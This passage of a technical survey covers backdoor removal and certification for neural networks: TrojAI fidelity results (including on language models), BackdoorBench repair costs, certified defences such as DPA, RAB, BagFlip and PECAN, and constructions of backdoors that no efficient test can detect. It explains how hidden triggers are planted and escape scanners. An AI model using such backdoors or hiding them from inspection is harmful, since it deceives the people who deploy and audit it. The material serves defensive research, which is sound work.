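A model that resists re-activation of its backdoor may still give wrong answers. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) compares a new pruning method with FT-SAM and SAU on traffic signs. SAU was the best at keeping altered triggers from producing the target class. But all three methods recovered the true class about equally often, so the additional inputs that SAU kept out of the target class were mostly assigned to another wrong class.

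### What the TrojAI repair rounds achieved

TrojAI combined attack success and clean accuracy into a single score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{CA}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{CA}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so the score depends only on clean accuracy.

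In the 2024 image classification round, simple weight pruning left an attack success rate of 24%. Clean accuracy was 71% on backdoored models and only 51% on clean models, and fidelity was 0.52. The best method that Reese and colleagues describe, PSMA from the research institute SRI, lowered attack success to 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96% on backdoored models and 98% on clean models. Its fidelity is 0.97 in their table but 0.94 in their text.

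PSMA leaves the backdoor in the model's weights. A second network corrects the model's activations on each input by comparing them with its activations on 300 reference images, so the protection works only while this network is running. SRI trained the second network on 288 example classifiers, half of them with patch triggers, and it may do worse against triggers that look different.

Other teams changed the weights. SEAM first trains the model on clean data with random labels to erase both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with correct labels. ETF-FT replaces the final layer with fixed, evenly spread weight vectors and fine-tunes the other layers on clean data.

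Results for language models were much worse. The programme replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left the average attack success rate at 66%. The entry with the lowest attack success rate, 41%, scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four answers. The leaderboard's averages imply that about three in seven of the models were clean, so returning every model unchanged would have scored 1 on those and 0 on the rest, for an average fidelity of about 0.43.

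Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. The methods can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

### What the repair costs

The usual source for comparing costs is BackdoorBench. Wu and colleagues implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences in it and published results for 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and setting. Besides the defence effectiveness rate, they report a robust improvement rate (RIR), which rewards a repair for restoring the correct answers on triggered inputs:

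$$\mathrm{RIR} = \frac{\max(0, -\Delta_{\mathrm{RA}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

As before, each $\Delta$ is a drop, and RA is robust accuracy. Suppose a repair lowers attack success from 99% to 2% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91%, and raises robust accuracy from 1% to 70%. The defence effectiveness rate is then 0.975, but the RIR is only 0.835, because many triggered images still get a wrong label. This gap tended to widen as the number of classes grew, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

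Both ratings measure the loss of clean accuracy only on backdoored models. Xu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model without a backdoor loses under the same repair. For each backdoored model, they trained a twin with the same code, settings and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, because BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. They checked that the twin's attack success rate stayed below 5%, then applied the same defence to both models. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

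The next table gives the average losses in percentage points for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Most rows are averages over eleven pairs of models, but the Neural Cleanse row covers only the eight pairs in which the backdoor was removed.

| Defence | Loss on the backdoored model | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
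| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's score by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. ABL ruined most twins, probably because it always unlearns the examples with the lowest loss, which are ordinary images when the data isn't poisoned.

SAU reduced the twins' accuracy more than the backdoored models' because the twins had more to lose. The twins began at 93.7% on average and the backdoored models about two points lower, but after SAU they were less than one point apart. Part of the difference between the two columns therefore comes from the different starting points, so it doesn't measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues found no way to separate the two effects.

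The result for ANP is optimistic because BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold by measuring attack success on the test set. With a rule that a real defender could use, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the amount of clean data used. Fine-pruning lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Published accuracy losses are therefore comparable only if the papers used clean sets of the same size.

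These figures are useful to a defender who repairs every download without scanning it first. If a share $p$ of the models have a backdoor, the expected cost is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}} + p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}$$

With one backdoored model in ten and the BadNets figures above, I-BAU would cost about 5.5 points per model and fine-tuning about 0.2.

### Why some repairs seemed to improve accuracy

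On BackdoorBench, fine-tuning appears to raise the clean accuracy of models with WaNet, BPP or input-aware backdoors. Xu and colleagues traced this to the learning rate during the original training. Training normally ends with a low learning rate, which improves accuracy. For these three attacks, the benchmark copied a schedule designed for runs of 600 to 1,000 passes through the data, in which the learning rate first drops after pass 100. BackdoorBench stops at pass 100, so the rate never drops. The networks remain under-trained, and fine-tuning them on clean data provides some of the missing training.

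Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table shows the twins' accuracy before repair, then the average change after fine-tuning, fine-pruning or NAD.

| Twin | Learning rate | Accuracy before repair | Change after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never drops (original) | 91.50% | +1.84 points |
| WaNet | Drops | 94.18% | −0.78 points |
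| BadNets | Drops (original) | 93.71% | −0.50 points |
| BadNets | Never drops | 91.09% | +2.08 points |

The apparent gain varied with the learning-rate schedule, not with the attack. The schedule also affected removal. The three methods removed BadNets in all 33 runs with the normal schedule, but in only 15 of 33 when the learning rate never dropped.

The defence effectiveness rate hides the problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero loss. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite the benchmark, and found two whose claims that removal doesn't reduce accuracy depend on the under-trained models. One of them, CGD, reported a 3.4-point accuracy gain on WaNet. In a rerun, CGD also raised the unpoisoned twin's accuracy by 2.43 points, but lowered it by 0.41 points with the corrected schedule.

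The error distorts averages over several attacks, but it does not affect rankings of defences against a single attack, since all of them start from the same backdoored model. Xu and colleagues ran their own experiments only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the side effects of removal may differ for larger images.

A defender cannot train an exact clean twin of the model without knowing which images the attacker poisoned. They can still estimate how much accuracy a repair loses by applying it to an independent clean model with the same architecture and training recipe. This estimate was off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. It was off by 1.58 to 6.79 points for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, so the defender would need to average several clean models for these methods.

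### An acceptance checklist

Before repairing the model, the defender should save a copy, set aside clean images for testing, and decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose. With 500 test images and an accuracy of 92%, the margin of error is about 2.4 points either way, so a small loss may go undetected. A model can pass every check below and still have a backdoor, because the defender is guessing what the trigger looks like.

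| Check | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|
| Measure clean accuracy, overall and for each class | The repair was too strong or the clean set too small. A drop in one class may mean that the repair suppressed the wrong target or that the clean set had too few images of that class. |
| Apply a newly reconstructed trigger to clean images | A planted or natural trigger still works, and the model needs another repair. |
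| Count how many of those images get their true label | The repair blocks the target class, but the trigger still causes errors. |
| Scan again and compare the result with scans of clean models | The model may have a remaining backdoor or a second target class, or the scan may be a false alarm. Testing the recovered pattern helps to tell these apart. |
| Plant several kinds of test backdoor in copies of the original model and repair them | The method or its settings are too weak for this model. |
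| Retrain copies of the repaired model and a clean model briefly with the reconstructed trigger | If the repaired model learns the trigger much faster, the repair probably suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Further training on untrusted data would be risky. |
| Repeat the trigger tests after the compression, fine-tuning or distillation planned for deployment | The change activated a conditional backdoor or restored one that the repair had suppressed. |
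| Apply the same repair to a clean model | A large loss means that the method itself is costly, and more clean data or a gentler method may help. A gain suggests that the clean model was under-trained, so it cannot show the true cost. |

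## Certifying a model against poisoned data and triggers

The acceptance tests for a repaired model all depend on a guess about the trigger. A certificate instead assumes a limit on the size of the attack and covers every attack within that limit, including those not yet invented. The defender usually has to control training to obtain a certificate, and often has to train hundreds or thousands of networks.

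### What a certificate states

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) measures an attack by the number of training examples the attacker inserts or deletes. For example, if a photograph has a certificate of size 39, any training set that differs from the defender's by at most 39 insertions and deletions would produce the same prediction for that photograph.

A certificate also helps a defender whose data is already poisoned. If the attacker inserted 30 images and the certificate covers at least 30 deletions, training on the clean dataset would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, because a network trained on clean data makes mistakes too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given size.

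Older guarantees bounded how much poisoned data could lower average accuracy, assuming that the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution. Levine and Feizi point out that these guarantees do not apply to specific test samples.

Altering an image counts as two changes, deleting the original and inserting the new version. The attack in the running example stamps and relabels 500 existing images, so it makes 1,000 changes. An attacker who adds 500 new images makes only 500.

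### Deep Partition Aggregation step by step

Levine and Feizi's method, DPA, divides the training data among many networks so that each example can influence only one of them:

1. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and divide it by the number of parts $k$. The remainder decides which part the example joins. With 250 parts, an image whose pixels add up to 390,127 goes into part 127.
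2. Sort the examples in each part and train one network on them with a fixed random seed, so that the same data always produces the same network.
3. Classify a new image with all $k$ networks and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower class number.

The defender must assign each example to a part based on that example alone. If the defender instead put the first 200 images in one part and the next 200 in another, inserting one image at the front would shift all the others and could change every network.

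With the remainder rule, each insertion or deletion changes one part and therefore at most one vote. The worst change moves a vote from the winning class $c$ to its closest rival, which narrows the gap by two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$, the certificate has size

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ adds one vote for a rival that would win a tie. Suppose that 140 of 250 networks vote for "truck", 60 for "bird" and the other 50 for various classes. If 40 votes switch from "truck" to "bird", each class has 100. The prediction would still hold if "truck" won ties. But "bird" comes before "truck" in the usual numbering of CIFAR-10, so "bird" wins the tie and the prediction is guaranteed to hold for only 39 changed votes. This certifies it against 39 inserted images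 or 19 altered ones.

The 1% attack is far outside this limit. To survive 1,000 changes, "truck" would need a lead of at least 2,000 votes, so the defender would need at least 2,000 networks. With exactly 2,000, each network would have about 25 training images, and all the networks would have to vote "truck". Against 500 inserted images, the minimum is 1,000 networks with 50 images each.

The table gives the attack sizes for which Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images. The last column shows a variant, SS-DPA, for attackers who can change labels but not images. Each network in SS-DPA is trained on all the images but only the labels in its own part.

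| Dataset | Insertions or deletions | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | More than 500 | More than 600 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | More than 300 |

A certificate covering nine changes to the CIFAR-10 training set does not protect even against Narcissus, which needed only 25 poisoned images. The larger certified numbers for SS-DPA do not help against a stamped square, because they apply only if no image has been altered. Certified numbers are much higher for digits than for photographs because a network can learn to recognise digits from fewer examples.

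Training DPA does not take much more computation than training a single network, because the parts are disjoint and one pass through all of them covers each image once. Prediction takes more computation, because each prediction requires running all $k$ networks.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improved the certificates by dividing the training data into smaller parts and using each part to train several networks. A poisoned image can then affect a group of networks, but the attacker cannot freely choose which networks are in that group. Some may already vote for the wrong class, so poisoning them gains the attacker nothing.

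There may be little room for further improvement of this kind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if learning a task requires $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate at most on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that needs 200 of the 50,000 training images, $N/n$ is 250. If the conjecture is true, DPA and its extension are already within a constant factor of the limit when they use the most data-efficient learner. Larger certificates would then require networks that learn from fewer images.

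### Why a trigger can get around a certificate for poison

A DPA certificate applies to one fixed input, but a backdoor attacker changes the input as well as the training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that using DPA against backdoors requires the extra assumption that the trigger does not work on a model trained without poison.

Suppose the truck with 140 votes now carries a trigger that by itself moves 30 votes to "bird", as an adversarial example might. The count is now 110 to 90, so ten poisoned images are enough to produce a tie, which "bird" wins. The certificate of 39 for the plain photograph was correct, but it did not cover the photograph with the trigger.

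If the trigger moves 50 votes, "bird" wins by 110 to 90 without any poison. DPA then certifies "bird". The certificate is also correct, because the same networks trained on clean data would have made the same mistake.

A trigger that is a small square in the corner of an image probably changes few votes on its own. Narcissus triggers are more dangerous here because the attacker computes them on an unpoisoned network. A certificate against backdoors therefore has to cover limited changes to the training data and the test input together.

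### Adding noise to the data and the input

RAB, which Weber and colleagues first released in 2020, is based on randomised smoothing. In its original form, randomised smoothing protects a trained network from adversarial examples. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common prediction. A small change to the image barely affects the distribution of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change the share of copies assigned to each class.

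RAB treats the whole training set and the test input as one very long list of numbers and adds Gaussian noise to all of them. The defender trains many networks, each on a different noisy version of the training set, and takes a vote on noisy copies of the input. Let $\delta_i$ be the attacker's change to training image $i$, $\delta_{\text{test}}$ the change to the test input, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. If the top class has a vote share of at least $p_1$ and every other class at most $p_2$, the standard smoothing bound is

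$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2 + \|\delta_{\text{test}}\|_2^2} \; < \; \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With vote shares of 90% and 10% and $\sigma = 1$, the limit is 1.28. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of this strength already hides much of the picture. A black-and-white 3 × 3 square on a mid-grey background changes 27 colour values by 0.5 each, a distance of 2.6. One stamped image is therefore already outside the limit.

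Levine and Feizi criticised an early version of RAB for this reason. For a training set of 13,007 digits, its largest reported certificate was equivalent to changing two pixels in the entire set. That version also covered only clean-label attacks, so its guarantee would not apply if an attacker relabelled an image, however faint the trigger.

### BagFlip and PECAN

*BagFlip*, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published in 2022, reduces the amount of poison in each network's training data. For each network, the defender draws a bag, a small random sample of $k$ training examples drawn with replacement. The defender replaces some pixel values and labels in the bag with random ones, then trains the network on it. Some pixels of the test input are also replaced with random values.

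The certificate depends on how many values differ between the clean and the attacked version. Suppose a trigger changes five pixels of a black-and-white digit and the attacker also changes the label. If two poisoned images land in a bag, they contribute 2 × (5 + 1) = 12 changed values, and the trigger on the test input adds five more, for a total of 17. If no poisoned images land in the bag, only the five values in the test input differ. The proof averages over the possible numbers of poisoned images in a bag, weighted by their probabilities.

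Measuring a trigger by the number of pixels it changes works for a small square but not for a faint pattern over the whole image. Rose and Oprea (2026) point out in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that BagFlip treats the label as one more pixel, so it can certify against changed labels only when there are as many classes as possible pixel values. It can do this for a black-and-white dataset with two digit classes, but not for one with all ten.

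PECAN (2023), from the same three researchers, avoids random noise in training by combining DPA with a certificate for the test input. The defender trains networks on disjoint parts of the training data and checks whether any trigger within a stated limit could change each network's vote. If the check cannot rule out a change, the defender counts that vote as one the attacker can win.

In the DPA example, suppose that 10 of the 140 votes for "truck" and 10 of the 50 votes for other classes lack a guarantee. In the worst case, the trigger moves all 20 to "bird", which then has 80 votes against 130 for "truck". The remaining lead of 50 withstands 24 insertions or deletions, since "bird" wins ties. This is down from 39, but the certificate now covers the trigger as well.

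### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy, a standard for learning from personal data, requires a training method to behave almost the same whether or not any one person's record is included. Such a method therefore also barely reacts to a single poisoned image.

Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in an allowed way and any set of outcomes $B$,

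$$\Pr[M(X) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(X') \in B] + \delta$$

A procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy for many pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Its privacy profile gives the smallest $\delta$ for each $\varepsilon$. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues build their certificates on these profiles in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026).

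The title refers to two equivalent descriptions of privacy. The primal one measures how well a statistical test could use the outcome to tell the two datasets apart, and it leads directly to a robustness certificate. The dual one, the privacy profile, makes it practical to combine different kinds of randomness, such as noise in training and on the test input.

Let $p_1$ be a lower bound on the winning class's probability and $p_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. Their main theorem certifies the prediction if

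$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1$$

The first term is the lowest probability an attack could give the winning class. The second is one minus the highest probability it could give the runner-up. Their sum exceeds one exactly when the winner's lowest probability is above the runner-up's highest. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives a simpler sufficient condition, $p_1 - p_2 > 2\delta(0)$.

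A second theorem adds test-time noise to DPA. If an attack changes $R$ of $N$ parts and the noise on the test input has the privacy profile $\delta_b$, then the whole procedure has the profile

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon)$$

If the attacker changes 10 of 100 parts and uses no trigger, $\delta(0)$ is 0.1, so the winner needs a lead of more than 20 percentage points, as in ordinary DPA. If the attacker also shifts the test image by a distance of 0.2, and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, $\delta_b(0)$ is about 0.16 and $\delta(0)$ is about 0.24. A lead of 49 points is then enough, and a smaller one may suffice under the full theorem.

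Saxena and colleagues apply the same framework to DP-SGD, a private training method. At each step, DP-SGD picks a random batch, shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a set length, and adds Gaussian noise before updating the weights. A poisoned example's contribution therefore has the same limit as any other example's, and the noise partly hides it.

The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 covered attackers who both insert or delete training examples and make a small change to the test image. DP-SGD ran for 8 passes through MNIST and 10 through CIFAR-10, with an average batch size of 128 images. For comparison, DPA split the training data into 100 parts for CIFAR-10 and 100 or 130 for MNIST.

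For attacks on the training data alone, the new analysis gave DP-SGD higher certified accuracy than earlier work. One of the earlier certificates, published in 2023 by Shijie Liu, Cullen and colleagues, may have been wrong. Saxena and colleagues say it did not account for how an attack's influence grows with the number of changed examples, and they compared against a corrected version.

Certifying DP-SGD requires training many models to estimate the class probabilities. For $R$ insertions and deletions, the defender must also check $R + 1$ cases, from all insertions to all deletions.

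All the networks in these experiments started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which helps them learn from little data or under heavy noise. The certificates therefore cover changes to the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training data but not to the pretrained weights. If the ResNet-18 already had a backdoor, as in the BadBone attack, every network would inherit it.

### One framework for several kinds of change

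Rose and Oprea describe an attack with limits on four quantities: the number of poisoned training examples $m$, the change to each image $\varepsilon_f$, the change to each label, and the change to the test input $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$. Their attacker alters existing examples but does not insert or delete any.

The defender draws a random bag for each network, adds noise to its images and, if necessary, its labels, and later adds noise to the test input too. The proof then has to show that the clean and the attacked data look similar after this treatment. It measures the difference with f-divergences, a family of distances between probability distributions:

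$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[f\!\left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}|u-1|$ gives the total variation distance, which is 0.2 between a fair coin and one that lands heads 70% of the time. Rose and Oprea mostly use hockey-stick divergences, which also define a privacy profile.

With $n$ training examples there are $n^k$ possible bags, far too many to check one by one. Their main theorem allows the defender to group the bags by the number $s$ of poisoned examples they contain, which leaves only $k + 1$ groups. For Gaussian noise, the total divergence is at most

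$$\tau_f = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \Pr[s \text{ poisoned in the bag}] \;\cdot\; \delta_f\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2 + \varepsilon_{\text{te}}^2}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\delta_f(r)$ is the divergence between two Gaussian distributions whose centres are $r$ standard deviations apart. If $\tau_f$ is small enough compared with the lead in the vote, the prediction is certified.

Bags help because each contains few poisoned images, which keeps the distance in the formula small. MNIST-17, one of the test sets, has 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7. Suppose an attacker alters 2% of them, or 260 images, by a distance of 1 each, and shifts the test image by 1 as well. RAB trains on all 260 poisoned images, so the total distance is $\sqrt{261}$, or about 16. A bag of 100 images contains about two of them, so its distance is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. With $\sigma = 1$, a distance of 1.7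 would require a vote share of about 96% in a two-class problem. At a distance of 16, the required share is so close to 100% that no realistic number of networks could establish it.

In experiments, the new method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% on MNIST-17 with 2% of the images poisoned, while RAB certified essentially nothing beyond 0.5%. This is still a weak result for a task that is trivial for most classifiers, and it applies only to clean-label attacks with small triggers. A square that turns five black pixels white has a size of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, which is more than twice the limit on trigger size.

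Larger changes quickly remove the advantage of adding noise to the images. In tests on MNIST without a trigger, the certificate for a limit of 2 per image was almost the same as for unlimited changes. The defender might as well use plain bagging, which assumes that a single poisoned image can take over the network trained on its bag. Plain bagging certifies a prediction when

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

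The right-hand side must be below 1, since the lead cannot exceed 100%. If 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned, each bag can therefore hold at most 68 images, or about seven per class. Rose and Oprea used bags of 1,000 images in their backdoor tests on CIFAR-10. At that size, plain bagging could certify against at most 34 poisoned images, even if every network agreed.

Adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes. On MNIST-17, it extended the certificates to attacks on 3.5% of the training set. With more classes, the noise did too much damage, because the label is the only information a network gets about the right answer.

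Training these ensembles takes a lot of compute. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 small networks for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble, with 200 passes through each bag. On CIFAR-10 with bags of 1,000 images, training every network for just one pass means processing a million images, 20 times the size of the training set.

The number of networks also limits what the defender can prove, because their votes are only a sample. Rose and Oprea keep the chance of any false certificate across the whole test set below 0.1%. At that level, even with 1,000 unanimous votes on CIFAR-10, the defender can prove only that the true vote share is at least about 98%.

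| Method | Limit on training data | Covers a change to the test input | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Number of insertions and deletions | No | One per part |
| RAB | Total change to all images, with labels unchanged | Small changes, through added noise | Many, each on the full noisy dataset |
| BagFlip | Number of examples and changed values in each | A limited number of changed pixels | Many, each on a small noisy bag |
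| PECAN | Number of insertions and deletions | Yes, through a certificate for each network | One per part |
| DP-SGD with test noise | Number of insertions and deletions | Small changes, through added noise | Many, each on the full dataset |
| Rose and Oprea | Number of altered examples, and the change to each image and label | Small changes, through added noise | 1,000 to 10,000, each on a small noisy bag |

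Saxena and colleagues apply a stricter standard to RAB than the one used in the table, arguing that RAB's definition of robustness does not capture joint changes to the training data and the test input. Rose and Oprea use RAB's Gaussian noise to derive a joint bound for their comparison.

### Certified detection

Certificates can also apply to a detector's verdict on a whole model. Xiang, Xiong and Li proposed such a detector, CBD, in 2023. It inspects a finished model, so defenders can use it on models they did not train.

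The defender takes a clean image from each class, adds random noise to many copies, and records how often the model chooses each class. They average these shares over the images and keep the largest average. A clean ten-class model mostly still classifies the noisy copies correctly, so each class averages about 10%. A backdoor with a small, noise-resistant trigger can make the model more likely to classify noisy copies of every image as the backdoor's target class. If "bird" averages 40%, the defender has reason to suspect a backdoor.

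To set the threshold, the defender calculates the same number for a group of clean models. CBD flags the suspect model if it scores higher than nearly all of them. This calibration gives a probabilistic bound on the false-alarm rate, provided the clean models are comparable to the one under inspection.

CBD is also guaranteed to detect an attack if the trigger is small enough and keeps working under enough noise. This guarantee covers the detection of a class of attacks, whereas DPA guarantees individual predictions. A model that passes may still have a backdoor whose trigger is too large or too sensitive to noise for the guarantee to apply. The defender cannot check whether the condition holds without the trigger.

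### Certificates for a downloaded or repaired model

DPA, RAB and the other training certificates cover the procedure from raw data to prediction, so they do not apply to a network that someone else trained and the defender later repaired with fine-tuning, pruning or LMR. The next section discusses provable removal, which exists only for restricted classes of functions.

Using DPA for the repair itself would not solve the problem. Suppose a defender makes 50 copies of a backdoored network and fine-tunes each on a different part of the clean set. Their votes would certify predictions against a few poisoned images in that set. But if the backdoor survives in all 50 copies, they will all classify a truck with the square as a bird, and this wrong answer will receive the largest possible certificate.

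The TrojAI programme faced the same limitation because it focused on finished models. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a red team or certification body test models before deployment. Approval from such a body would be a judgement based on tests, not a mathematical certificate.

A defender can still certify individual predictions of a finished model against small changes to the input. If randomised smoothing gives an image a certificate of size 0.5, every image within that distance gets the same label. A trigger that changes the image by less than 0.5 therefore cannot have changed the label, even if the network has a backdoor, because the image without the trigger is also within that distance. The 3 × 3 square changes the image by about 2.6, so it would need a much larger certificate.

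For patches, a defender can limit the area of the image that each vote depends on. Levine and Feizi's certificate for adversarial patches does this. In one version, the network classifies an image many times, seeing only a narrow vertical strip each time. With 32 strips, each four pixels wide, a 3 × 3 square can touch only six of them. It can therefore change at most six votes and cut the lead by at most 12, so a lead of 13 is safe wherever the square is and whatever the network learned about it. An ordinary downloaded classifier would probably do badly on four-pixel strips, so the defender would first have to retrain it on them.

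## What theory says about detecting and removing backdoors

Better scanners would catch more backdoors, but some backdoors may be impossible for any scanner to detect. The results theorists have proved about detection and removal depend on what the attacker controls, what the defender can see, and what counts as a successful repair.

### Planted features and natural ones

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a trigger is just another feature of the data. In their main example, an attacker pastes hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats. The pictures look plausible and their labels are still correct, but adding a hat to a picture of something else pushes the trained network towards "cat".

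Suppose instead that nobody touched the data and that many of the photographed cats happened to wear hats. The two training sets could be identical. A detector that uses only the data must return the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them, regardless of its computing power. Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with examples, not a formal theorem. Some of the examples are natural trojans. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a "deer" classification more likely.

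Every defence therefore relies on some assumption about the attack or the data. Activation clustering assumes that poison forms a separate group, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output, such as the margin of the correct label, on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ other training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

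$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A feature is strong if one more training example of it helps the network a great deal with that feature, as with a picture of a rare dog breed. One more picture with grass in it changes little, so grass is a weak feature. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and a defender would have no reason to flag the trigger first. Measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data to plot the strength of a red square added to 1% of CIFAR-10, though their detector uses an approximation that needs less computation.

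The argument about hats applies to a defender who has only the dataset. A defender who also knows where the pictures came from, or who has trusted pictures of cats without hats, has more information.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study a dishonest contractor who trains a classifier for a client. The contractor delivers a classifier $\tilde h$ in place of the honestly trained $h$, and keeps a secret key that lets them slightly change any input so that $\tilde h$ classifies it differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ noticeably better than guessing.

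This definition has a black-box version, in which the tester can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which the tester also sees every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, a 2026 paper on one of the constructions below, notes that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a tester who has the weights can run all the same queries.

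The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a reasonable time, even after seeing many signed ones. The contractor proceeds as follows:

1. Take any finished classifier and treat part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. In a CIFAR-10 image, for example, a 512-bit signature would fit in the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 colour values.
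2. Add a component that checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is invalid, return the original classifier's answer. If it is valid, return a different one.

To activate the backdoor, the contractor signs the message part of an image and writes the signature into the lowest bits of the image's colour values, changing each value by at most 1/255.

The clean and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so anyone who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding a trigger. This holds even for a defender who can read the weights, so trigger inversion must fail. That defender might still notice the component that checks signatures and learn that the model has a backdoor, but could not produce a new triggered input, even after seeing existing ones.

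The white-box construction hides the backdoor from a defender who reads the weights. It works for random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer of a network at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest contractor draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The dishonest one picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign and so reverses the classification. For example, if $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If adding $s$ raises the sum by 3.5, the cosine becomes −0.81.

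The vectors look normally distributed except along the secret direction, where their projections bunch at regular intervals. Finding that direction is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers rely on to protect data from quantum computers. Spectral signatures could not reveal it unless they also provided a way to solve those problems. A similar construction works for a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, under a different hardness assumption. Unlike the signature backdoor, the Fourier one is easy to copy, because anyone who has both a triggered input and the original can subtract one from the other to obtain $s$.

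### How far undetectability reaches

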